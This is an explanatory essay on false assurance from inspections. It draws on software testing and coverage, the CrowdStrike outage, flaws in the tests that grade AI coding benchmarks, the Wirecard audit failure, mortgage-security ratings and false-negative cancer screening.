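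Studies of real faults have reached conflicting conclusions. Chen and colleagues describe a 2014 study of 357 real faults in which killing mutants correlated with detecting real faults more strongly than statement coverage did. The 2018 study found only a weak link once it fixed the size of the suites, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its design. In their own experiment, the best approach at every suite size was to choose tests by coverage until no test added more, then by mutants killed. They also shrank suites that could detect a fault. Suites that kept their original coverage often stopped detecting the fault, while most of those that still killed the same mutants continued to detect it. On this evidence, mutation score indicates sensitivity better than coverage does, at least for faults that some existing test can find.

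### What coverage can show

Heartbleed, a security bug that became public in 2014, illustrates where coverage doesn't help. It was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A computer could send a short message, state that it was a long one, and ask for it back. OpenSSL then copied out the stated number of bytes, including whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could be passwords or private keys. The fault was a missing check on the length. Ordinary messages run every line of that code without trouble, so a coverage report would have no unrun line to list. Groce and colleagues looked at the mutants (slightly altered copies) that a commonly used tool makes from the code and found none that would have led a tester to the problem.

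Apple's "goto fail" bug was a duplicated line that jumped to the end of a function. The second copy always ran, so the program never reached the step that verifies a server's signature. A coverage report would have listed that step as unrun, no matter which tests were run.

Coverage is best used to find code that no test has run. Tests cannot have checked a line they never ran, but they may have run a line without checking it, so a low coverage figure is more informative than a high one. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find untested code, although Groce and colleagues caution that nobody knows how often testing that code would have caught an important bug. Apple's testers might have seen that no test ran the step and still left it untested, because the failure it guards against is awkward to simulate.

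### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The crashes grounded flights, took television channels off air and disrupted banks and hospitals, according to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through causing global tech outage*. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage*.

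CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor works partly inside the core of Windows, so an error there can bring down the whole machine. The company updates the sensor with new versions of the program and, more often, with small files of rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that the company introduced in February. The type was defined so that a rule could examine 21 pieces of data, or fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

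The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule required the sensor to read the 21st field. CrowdStrike's engineers had picked 12 automated test cases to represent normal use. The rules in all of them had a wildcard, a pattern that accepts anything, in that field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 5 March the new type also passed a stress test, which used a rule written to match any possible value. That test didn't make the sensor read the 21st field either, because the rule accepted any value there without checking it. CrowdStrike released its first live rule of this type the same day and three more in April, and all four worked.

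One of the two rules CrowdStrike released in July required specific text in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked both rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of a list of 20 and crashed Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes the decision to release the July rules to the testing in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier successful releases. The 12 test cases, the stress test and the four live rules never read the 21st field, so they could not have detected this fault. The Validator did examine the field, but it took the number 21 from the same definition that did not match the code.

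A coverage report would probably not have helped, because it shows only which existing lines the tests ran. CrowdStrike publishes no coverage figures, but one of the faults it lists is that the sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. Heartbleed was also caused by a missing check.

CrowdStrike has since added that check, and its build tools now compare the number of fields in the definition with the number supplied. Its automated tests put a specific pattern in every field in turn, and it now tests each new rule before release instead of testing only the first rule of each type. It also releases rules to a small group of machines before the rest. This staged release doesn't help the tests find faults, but it limits the damage from faults they all miss.

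### Tests that grade AI-written code

AI companies rely on test suites to score models that write software. SWE-bench, a set of problems published in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the developers fixed the bug. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model doesn't see. The developers wrote some of these tests for their own fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

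*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines models' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers generated new tests to find patches that behaved differently from the developers' own. They treated these patches as suspicious but not necessarily wrong, since a bug can have more than one good fix, and judged 22 of them (28.6%) to be wrong. Some of the 22 had passed because the tests never reached the faulty branch. The benchmark uses only a selection of the developers' tests, but running all of them would have caught only half of the 22. The researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which raises the models' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among the suspicious ones.

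Tests can also reject correct patches, the equivalent of a false alarm in other inspections. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a 500-problem version of the benchmark, in which three engineers had already reviewed each problem. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these 138. In one, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

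Those 138 problems were not a random sample, and the rate of flaws is probably lower among problems that models solve easily. But even if all the others were sound, about one in six of the 500 would be flawed. A pass on a flawed problem is also suspicious, because a model can hardly guess a name that the problem doesn't state. OpenAI found that its later model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a feature from a later release of the software, which it had evidently seen in training. Such a pass is weak evidence that the model can fix bugs it has never seen.

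OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides mostly independent supporting evidence. It audits the whole set and judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

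OpenAI's reviewers also found tasks with the opposite problem, where the tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found it in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the reviews covered only 286 suspect tasks that an automated filter had picked out, partly from records of failed attempts. Tasks with weak tests tend to produce passes, which leaves fewer failures for such a filter to detect.

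## Why do companies fail soon after a clean audit?

Some companies collapse within months of a clean audit. In a clean audit, the auditor gives an unqualified opinion, a signed statement that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Unlike a software tester, who can run the program, she works mainly from documents and explanations, and the managers who supply most of them may want to mislead her.

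A company can fail soon after a clean audit even when its accounts are accurate. Accounts describe the past, and a business that was solvent in December can lose its main customer in March. The auditor also considers whether the company is a "going concern", meaning it can keep trading, usually for at least 12 months. If she sees serious doubt, the company has to disclose it and she draws attention to it in her report. But she can use only what she is able to learn before she signs, and she isn't forecasting survival. Many companies survive the year after a going-concern warning, and many fail without having had one. An investor who takes the absence of a warning as a promise that the company will survive has false assurance, even if the auditor made no mistake.

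In other cases the accounts were false and the auditor did not notice.

### What an auditor checks

An auditor looks for errors large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. She first sets a threshold, called the materiality level. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, so she might choose €2 million for a company that earned €40 million. A clerk could steal €30,000 from that company without making its accounts materially wrong.

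An auditor cannot read every record. She might examine the largest invoices and a sample of the rest, comparing each with a delivery note and a payment. If she picks 60 of the smaller invoices at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 5% of all the smaller invoices could still be wrong, by the rule of three. The comparison also won't detect a fake invoice if someone has forged a matching delivery note.

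For important balances, the auditor asks outsiders. She writes to the company's bank, and the bank sends the balance directly to her. This works only if she controls the exchange. If a manager supplies the bank's address or hands her the reply, she is still relying on the manager.

Under international auditing standards, an audit should give "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and attach no percentage to it.

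Companies can also buy a review, which gives only "limited assurance" and is common for half-yearly accounts. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together, and does not normally write to banks or trace invoices. She reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. Like "no defects found" on the weld inspector's sheet, this describes what she noticed, whereas an auditor gives an opinion on the accounts themselves.

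### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor approves them. Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks would fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would then miss it.

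Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, and judges the inherent risk to be 80% and the control risk 50%. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so she has to plan enough work to catch seven in eight material misstatements.

The audit risk model uses the same quantities as Bayes' theorem. Inherent risk times control risk gives the base rate, here 40%, and detection risk is one minus the audit's sensitivity. Out of 100 such companies, 40 would present materially wrong accounts. The auditor would catch 35 of them and pass the other five, along with the 60 companies whose accounts were right. Five of the 65 companies with clean opinions, or 7.7%, would therefore have materially wrong accounts. If the 35 companies corrected their accounts and received clean opinions too, the share would be 5%.

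These inputs are the auditor's judgements, and dishonest managers can make several of them wrong at once. If the managers are running the fraud, they can override the company's checks, so the control risk is 100% and the audit risk doubles to 10%. If they also forge the documents she relies on, and the true detection risk is 80%, the audit risk is 64%, but she would still have recorded 5% in her working papers.

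### The expectations gap

The public often expects more from an audit than auditors deliver, a difference accountants call the audit expectations gap. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided it into three parts. Some expectations, such as a guarantee that the company contains no fraud, are unreasonable because meeting them would be impossible or would cost more than it was worth. Others are reasonable, but the law and the auditing standards do not require auditors to meet them, so the standards are deficient. The rest of the gap is deficient performance, where auditors do badly what the standards already require.

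For *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Porter asked auditors, company officers, users of accounts and members of the public in New Zealand which duties auditors had, which they ought to have, and how well they performed them. She attributed 50% of the gap between expectations and perceived performance to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to deficient performance. These percentages are shares of unmet expectations, not of money lost, and they depend on respondents' opinions of auditors' work because Porter did not examine the work itself.

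### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German company that handled card and online payments. At its peak in 2018 it was worth €24 billion, and it replaced Commerzbank in Germany's main share index. It recorded much of its business through partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, and said trustees were holding large sums for it in Asian bank accounts. EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, gave it clean audit opinions for close to a decade.

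The *Financial Times* began publicly questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015 (Kahn, 2020, *Wirecard shows auditing is broken. Here's why*). In March 2017 EY told Wirecard's finance chief that the company had not properly documented some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016, according to *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren*, an article in the German business magazine FINANCE. At the end of the month EY threatened to qualify its opinion, but a few days later it gave an unqualified one. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later went to court for EY's files to find out why.

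EY had trustees' confirmations of Wirecard's cash balances and what appeared to be confirmations from banks. But for several years it did not request crucial account information from a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to keep much of the money, according to a 2024 *Financial Times* report carried by The Irish Times. A trustee's letter is good evidence only if the letter is genuine and the trustee is honest. Otherwise, the letter will look the same whether or not the money exists, so checking it would almost never reveal that the money is missing.

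After more allegations in the press, Wirecard hired KPMG, another Big Four firm, for a special investigation more detailed than an annual audit. According to the NZ Herald, KPMG reported on 27 April 2020 that it had not received bank statements proving that about €1 billion had reached one of the trustees. It also could not determine whether the bank confirmations sent to EY were reliable, and it complained of missing original documents and long delays.

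Wirecard described the same investigation as a clean result. "Incriminating evidence for the public allegations of balance sheet forgery has not been identified," it announced, in a statement quoted by Geoffrey Smith of Investing.com. The following week, Wirecard claimed in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the disputed revenue had been "verified", and listed balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the supporting documents. KPMG had been unable to establish whether the money was there, but Wirecard presented this as finding nothing wrong.

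Wirecard collapsed within two months. On 18 June 2020 it disclosed that EY could not obtain enough evidence for €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, and that there were signs of false confirmations. Four days later it said that the money probably did not exist, and on 25 June it filed for insolvency. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts but had approved those for 2017 and 2018. A Munich court later declared both earlier sets void because they materially overstated the company's assets, as BTW Media reports.

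The criminal trial of Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two other managers began in December 2022. The defendants do not dispute that there was a huge fraud, but they do dispute who committed it, and Braun denies any part in it. As of December 2026, the judges planned to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026).

### The regulator's findings and EY's defence

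Germany's audit regulator, the Auditor Oversight Body (APAS, 2023), found that the auditors had breached their professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. It also banned the firm for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies. It made no ruling on seven other auditors because they had given up their licences.

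APAS did not publish its detailed reasoning. People who knew the details told the *Financial Times* that APAS had judged the audits "at the very least" negligent, and some grossly so, but had not established criminal intent. An earlier review for the German parliament found that EY missed signs of fraud risk, did not follow professional guidelines and accepted executives' spoken assurances on several key questions.

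EY says it regrets that "the collusive fraud at Wirecard was not uncovered earlier", according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. It appealed against the penalties but withdrew the appeal in 2024, saying it disagreed with some findings but wanted to end the proceedings. Wirecard's shareholders and insolvency administrator have sued EY for billions of euros. Germany's highest civil court has refused to let investors pursue EY in their joint case over misleading market information, because Wirecard's managers, not EY, published the false accounts. *Wirecard-Skandal*, a news agency report on the ruling, notes that investors can still sue EY for breach of its audit duties.

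There is good evidence that people deceived the auditors. Wirecard's former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG's investigators had requested and that EY also received, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). He made those forgeries, while denying any part in the wider fraud, in early 2020, so they cannot explain why EY approved the accounts for 2018 and earlier. The judges at the criminal trial have seen other forgeries, including false account balances.

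### Which part of the gap was it?

An annual audit cannot reasonably be expected to expose every forgery, as Kahn predicted EY would argue. KPMG's experience lends this some support, since even a special investigation did not prove that the money was missing. But investors only needed EY to withhold its approval, as it did in 2020, until it had verified the cash. Asking a bank to confirm an account's balance is a routine part of an audit.

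German law was also deficient because it limited EY's liability in a civil case to €4 million, a tiny fraction of the losses, unless there was criminal intent. Parliament changed the law in 2021, and Klaus-Peter Naumann, head of the German auditors' institute, describes the reform in Bloomberg Tax's *How the Wirecard Case Has Impacted the German Audit Market* (2023). Auditors of listed companies now face much higher liability limits, with no limit for gross negligence, and must give up a client after ten years. The changes he lists give auditors more reason to be careful, but they don't change the evidence an auditor needs before accepting that cash exists.

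The case therefore appears to be mainly one of deficient performance, the smallest part of the gap in Porter's survey. APAS judged EY against the duties that applied at the time and found breaches. The breaches alone don't prove that a proper audit would have exposed the fraud, but the presiding judge in the criminal trial has said that the affair would have come to light more than a year earlier if EY had acted differently. One notorious case is weak evidence of how large each part of the gap usually is, because journalists and regulators rarely investigate an audit that met every standard but fell short of someone's expectations.

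### How much do auditors find?

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, while external auditors were the first to detect only 2 or 3%.

For an investor, an audit's sensitivity is the chance that the auditor objects when the accounts are materially false. The 3% figure doesn't measure this, because most of the ACFE cases were thefts, often too small to be material in a large company, and only about 6% involved false financial statements. If all the frauds that external auditors found were among that 6%, the auditors would have been first to detect between a third and a half of the false-statement cases. That assumption isn't safe, but it shows how much the detection rate depends on which frauds are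 included in the denominator.

The count also leaves out undiscovered frauds and innocent errors that an auditor found and the company corrected before publication, and auditors get no credit in it where a tip came first. The ACFE's data on duration are more worrying for auditors, because frauds involving false financial statements had lasted a median of 24 months before anyone detected them. Where the victim had annual audits, a fraud that long would usually have gone undetected through at least one.

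American regulators publish a different figure. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) read the files of selected audits and record a serious deficiency if the auditor signed without enough evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the latest rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
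|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 60% | 34% |

The share of audits that are deficient does not measure how many false accounts auditors have approved. An auditor who never checks the bank balance has done deficient work even if the balance is correct, and one who gathers all the evidence that the standards require can still miss a skilful forgery.

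The rates also depend on which audits the inspectors choose. They pick mostly risky ones, so the results do not represent all of a firm's work. The 2025 rate for the Big Four together was 8%. That year, inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

Inspections of audits are also partial. At EY, inspectors looked at revenue in only 42 of the 64 audits they selected. A lower deficiency rate can mean better audits or less sensitive inspection. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that so large a fall in the Big Four's deficiency rates would happen by chance only once in 14,000 times. It suggests that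 the regulator may have become more lenient after the government replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but admits that this explanation involves "piling one speculation on top of another" because the inspection process is secret.

Measuring an audit's sensitivity would require testing it on accounts already known to be materially false, such as ones with planted faults. Neither the ACFE nor the PCAOB figures come from such a test.

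### What investors get from an audit

The fact that most approved accounts never turn out to be false is weak evidence that auditing works, because most accounts may be accurate anyway. If 2% of companies presented materially false accounts, an auditor who approved everything without opening a file would be right 98% of the time. Some false accounts also take years to come to light. Wirecard's 2018 accounts would have counted as an auditing success until June 2020.

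A stronger defence is that audits deter people from falsifying accounts, much as Sperko thinks random X-rays make welders more careful. If the prospect of an audit cut the share of companies with false accounts from 4% to 2%, investors would benefit even if the auditors never caught anyone. Counting detected frauds would not reveal this benefit. ACFE reports that organisations with anti-fraud controls have smaller losses and detect fraud sooner, which is consistent with deterrence, although such organisations may also be better run in other ways.

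Kahn doubts that auditors have enough incentive to look hard, because the companies they audit pay them, just as issuers of securities pay credit rating agencies. He suggests that stock exchanges hire auditors instead and pay them a bonus for uncovering significant misreporting. He concedes that even this might not have exposed Wirecard.

Deterrence also depends on what managers expect the auditor to check. A manager who has seen the auditor accept a trustee's letter without contacting the bank knows he would have to forge such a letter to deceive the auditor.

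## Why did top-rated mortgage securities fail in 2007 and 2008?

A credit rating, unlike an audit opinion, is a rating agency's forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, use scales that run from AAA, the safest grade, down to C or D. Grades in the BBB range or higher are called "investment grade" and the rest "junk".

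An AAA rating is the closest equivalent on this scale to a clean inspection result. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the rating agencies, put the historical expected loss on AAA investments at under 0.05%. Yet by the time of that hearing, the agencies had downgraded to junk 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit records), and 91% of those issued in 2007. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans between 2000 and 2007, according to staff of the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

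### How risky loans can back a safe security

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank pools many home loans and sells claims, called tranches, on the borrowers' payments. Holders of the senior tranche collect first, and holders of the junior tranche bear the first losses in return for a higher interest rate. The senior tranche can therefore be much safer than the average loan in the pool.

Suppose a pool holds ten loans of $100 each. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a borrower who defaults pays nothing. The senior tranche has first claim on $700, so its holders lose money only if at least four borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is 1.3%. In a pool of 100 such loans, with the senior tranche again claiming the first 70%, it takes 31 defaults to cause a loss, and the chance falls below one in 100 million.

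Now suppose that the borrowers share an economy. There is a 10% chance of a slump, in which each borrower has a 55% chance of defaulting. Otherwise the chance is 5%. Each loan is exactly as risky as before, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% is still 10%, but the senior tranche is far more dangerous:

| Chance that the senior tranche loses money | 10 loans | 100 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults are independent | 1.3% | Under 1 in 100 million |
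| Borrowers share a possible slump | 9.1% | 10% |

Adding loans to the pool protects investors against the bad luck of individual borrowers, but not against a slump. The two rows differ in the correlation between defaults. An analyst can't find that correlation by examining the loans one at a time, however carefully, and has to assume it or estimate it from past slumps.

### Securities built from other securities

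Mortgage pools also produced middle tranches, which were harder to sell than the AAA ones. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) created a new source of demand for these lower-rated tranches. To make a CDO, a bank bought middle tranches from many mortgage pools, put them into a new pool and divided that into tranches too. The agencies rated the new pool's top tranches AAA. Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

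Suppose each 100-loan pool has a middle tranche that absorbs losses from the 21st through 30th defaults, and a bank puts 100 of these tranches, each from a different pool, into a CDO. In a slump, about 55 borrowers in each pool default. Holders of a pool's senior tranche collect about $45 of every $70 they are owed, a loss of 36%. The middle tranches pay nothing, so even the CDO's AAA investors lose everything.

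An analyst who knew that each middle tranche had a 10% chance of becoming worthless could still underestimate the risk to the CDO's senior tranche. If the senior tranche could survive the loss of 30 middle tranches and she treated the pools as independent, she would again put its chance of a loss at under one in 100 million, when the true chance is 10%.

Real CDOs were not much more diverse than this one. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined the contents of more than 500 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70% of the assets were securities backed by home loans and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs, which were also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz regard underestimated correlation as one of the main causes of the ratings disaster, though they call their evidence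 anecdotal. For example, S&P's model for a different kind of CDO, backed by company debt, assumed no correlation between companies in different industries.

By February 2009, financial institutions had written down their assets by $520 billion. CDOs built on asset-backed securities, mostly housing-related, accounted for $218 billion of this, compared with $85 billion for mortgage-backed securities held directly. A write-down lowers an asset's recorded value, but the asset may still pay out later.

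### What the agencies took on trust

Lenders and banks gave the rating agencies data about the loans, such as borrowers' credit scores, and the agencies fed it into models that predicted how many loans would default. The agencies did not routinely check the loan files to see whether a borrower earned what the application claimed or whether the house was worth the appraiser's figure.

In January 2007, according to Levin, an S&P analyst was rating a Goldman Sachs security backed by loans from Fremont, a lender whose borrowers often fell behind on payments. The analyst asked two senior colleagues whether the loans needed any special treatment. One replied that S&P treated Fremont's loans no differently from others. The other asked whether the credit scores were current and, when told they were, wrote "You are good to go." That spring S&P and Moody's gave AAA ratings to five tranches backed by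 Fremont loans, and by 2010 all five were rated junk.

A model that assumes loan application forms are accurate cannot account for false information on them. Some S&P staff knew that the data might be false. One wrote in August 2006 of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud", but the agencies did not adjust their ratings for it.

The models also relied on experience with traditional 30-year fixed-rate loans, which had default rates of 1 to 2%. The agencies had little data on newer kinds, including loans that let borrowers pay so little each month that the debt grew. In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model, which required 40% more protection against losses for BBB-rated subprime securities. It didn't apply the new model to securities it had already rated, and neither did Moody's after tightening its own. Investors therefore kept relying on ratings from a method that the agencies had replaced.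 S&P later began to require a retest of existing ratings within a year of any model change.

### Issuer payment and ratings shopping

The issuer, the bank that put a security together, chose and paid the agencies that rated it. Levin compares this to a team paying the referee's salary. The three agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly from complex securities. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of the ratings model was late because staff had to "massage" its numbers "to preserve market share". But not all the emails show an agency yielding to commercial pressure. When a Merrill Lynch banker accepted a higher fee on the understanding that Moody's would seek "some middle ground" on the ratings, Moody's answered that its analysis was independent of its fees.

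Issuers could also get better ratings by asking several agencies for a view and hiring the most favourable one, a practice known as ratings shopping. This inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. If each of three agencies has a 10% chance of mistakenly passing a bad security, and their mistakes are independent, an issuer who needs only one pass has a 27% chance of getting one. Investors see the favourable rating and never learn about the other two opinions.

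Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping in some 28,000 tranches. After they allowed for the year of issue and the type of security, tranches with only one rating were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded. Among tranches first rated AAA, the gap was about 14 points in one version of the analysis, but in another it was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the raw figures, agencies had downgraded 13% of single-rated tranches by January 2008, compared with 16% of those with two ratings and 22% of those with three, but most single-rated tranches dated from 2005 or earlier, before the worst of the lending.

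Shopping of this kind can't explain most of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings, and hardly any of the CDO tranches had just one. An issuer can, however, put pressure on two agencies by threatening to drop either. The additional ratings also gave investors less reassurance than they might suggest. S&P and Moody's gave the same grade to 70% of the tranches that they both rated, and if the two agencies shared a mistaken assumption about house prices, agreement between them was little evidence that either was right. (Experiments with other kinds of inspector have since tested what happens when somebody else pays.)

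### From an opinion to a permission

Many buyers needed the rating whether or not they believed it. American regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated assets, and the rules of many pension funds barred them from buying debt rated below investment grade. Benmelech and Dlugosz give the example of an investor who may buy only investment-grade debt. She cannot lend to a company rated B, but she can buy the AAA tranche of a pool of loans to B-rated companies. The tranche also pays more interest than an ordinary bond with the same rating.

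The agencies did not bear the responsibility that usually comes with granting permission. A hedge fund sued over a CDO whose top four tranches kept their AAA ratings for only about six months. An S&P analyst had predicted in an email that such deals were "likely not to perform". The court still dropped S&P and Moody's from the case, because the law at the time did not let investors sue them even over reckless ratings, as Levin explains.

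A downgrade can also withdraw permission to hold a security, so some investors may have to sell one that has not missed a payment, just when others must do the same. Levin thinks the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. In response to the Senate's later report, S&P said its downgrades reflected the deterioration in credit quality and "were not a cause of it" (quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*).

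### How much did AAA investors lose?

A downgraded security does not necessarily default, and investors who held on to AAA mortgage-backed securities lost much less than the downgrades suggest. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) added up the losses by the end of 2013 on American home-loan securities sold without a government-backed guarantee. Those first rated AAA lost 2.3% on average, and the AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well. Ospina and Uhlig think this undermines the usual account that bad ratings of these securities were a major factor in the crisis.

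Their finding is compatible with Levin's 93%. S&P rates the probability of default rather than the size of the loss, so a security almost certain to lose 1% of its value deserves a junk rating. The order of payment also protected senior investors from most of the losses, as in the invented pool.

Even so, 2.3% is more than 40 times Levin's historical figure for AAA investments and more than double his figure for BBB, although the periods may not match. The average also reflects huge interventions by governments and central banks to support borrowers and lenders. It does not cover CDOs, whose AAA tranches had no such cushion. Investors who had to sell during the panic did not receive what the securities eventually paid.

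The agencies' main defence is that nobody expected such a fall in house prices. Moody's chief executive told the Senate, in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*, that the 2006 loans had at first performed much like subprime loans in the recession of 2000 and 2001. In his view, the AAA securities would have had enough protection if the economy had not worsened in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way".

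This defence is partly right. If one slump hits thousands of securities together, their downgrades are closer to one observation than to thousands, and a single disaster does not prove that the forecasters had the odds wrong. But an analyst who assigns a AAA rating claims that the security would survive almost any slump, including one without precedent. A record without a nationwide fall in prices could not show that such a fall was nearly impossible, just as Butler and Finelli's year without a joint failure could not show that their programs were independent.

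Moody's and S&P had also been warning publicly about the mortgage market since as early as 2003 while continuing to issue inflated ratings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that in the first nine months of 2008, Moody's average downgrade was 2.2 notches for company bonds and 5.6 for mortgage securities and similar products (a notch is one step on the rating scale). They take the size of these cuts as a sign that the original ratings were too high, though the housing slump hit mortgages harder than companies.

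### Private ratings since 2025

Similar concerns have returned over private credit, or loans made outside the banks and the public bond markets. American life insurers hold a growing amount of it, often with a private rating that the agency shows only to the issuer and a few investors. The rating still determines how much capital the insurer must hold. Smaller agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to regulators' figures in the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

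The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned in October 2025 that private credit ratings may be systematically inflated, as Harris and Healy (2025) report in *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*. A Columbia Business School paper that had not yet been peer reviewed reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). The paper's figures, as summarised in a rebuttal, *Private Credit* (2026), show that insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025. Compared with publicly rated bonds in the same regulatory class, the privately rated ones had fewer downgrades but more write-downs for lasting losses. AAA mortgage-backed securities had shown the opposite pattern, with many downgrades and small losses.

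The evidence is disputed. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, rejects the Columbia findings, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for state regulators, had earlier compared its own staff's ratings of 109 securities with later private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average, but the association retracted the comparison after the industry objected, The Royal Gazette reports. Since January 2026, the association has been able to override a private rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, so a rating inflated by exactly three would still stand.

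## Does a negative screening test give false reassurance?

Medical screening means testing people who have no symptoms, to find a disease while it is easier to treat. A result is "negative" if the test finds no sign of the disease. Someone with a negative result may later notice some bleeding, perhaps after a year, and have to decide whether to see a doctor. Medical researchers call false assurance from a negative result "false reassurance".

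We can't tell from the number of cases a test misses whether people who test negative then take less care. A test could miss half of all cancers without falsely reassuring anyone, if everyone who tested negative still reported symptoms promptly.

### Cancers found between screening rounds

Screening programmes invite people back at fixed intervals, such as every two years for bowel cancer in Britain. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a negative result and the next round. *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues, 2000) explains that not every interval cancer is a miss. Some started growing after the test, so the negative result was correct. Others were present but invisible to the method, like the tight cracks in the invented pipework, and others were visible but someone overlooked them.

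Radiologists in northern England re-examined the earlier X-rays of women with 167 interval breast cancers. They judged that 46% of the cancers were new, 26% had been overlooked and 11% had been invisible, and they couldn't classify the rest. They counted a cancer as overlooked only if at least two assessors identified it on the old image, because a radiologist who knows a tumour appeared later may find a trace that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A similar review in Nottingham classed 57% of 90 interval cancers as new and 22% as overlooked.

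To calculate a test's sensitivity, researchers need to know how many of the people screened had the disease at the time. Doctors investigate positive results but rarely investigate people who test negative, because there are so many of them and most are healthy. Researchers therefore usually have to wait and count the cancers that come to light later. This method makes the test look worse than it is if they count cancers that began after screening as misses, and better than it is if records are incomplete or someone with a slow-growing cancer dies of something else first. Petticrew and colleagues warn that studies based on routine records tend to overestimate sensitivity.

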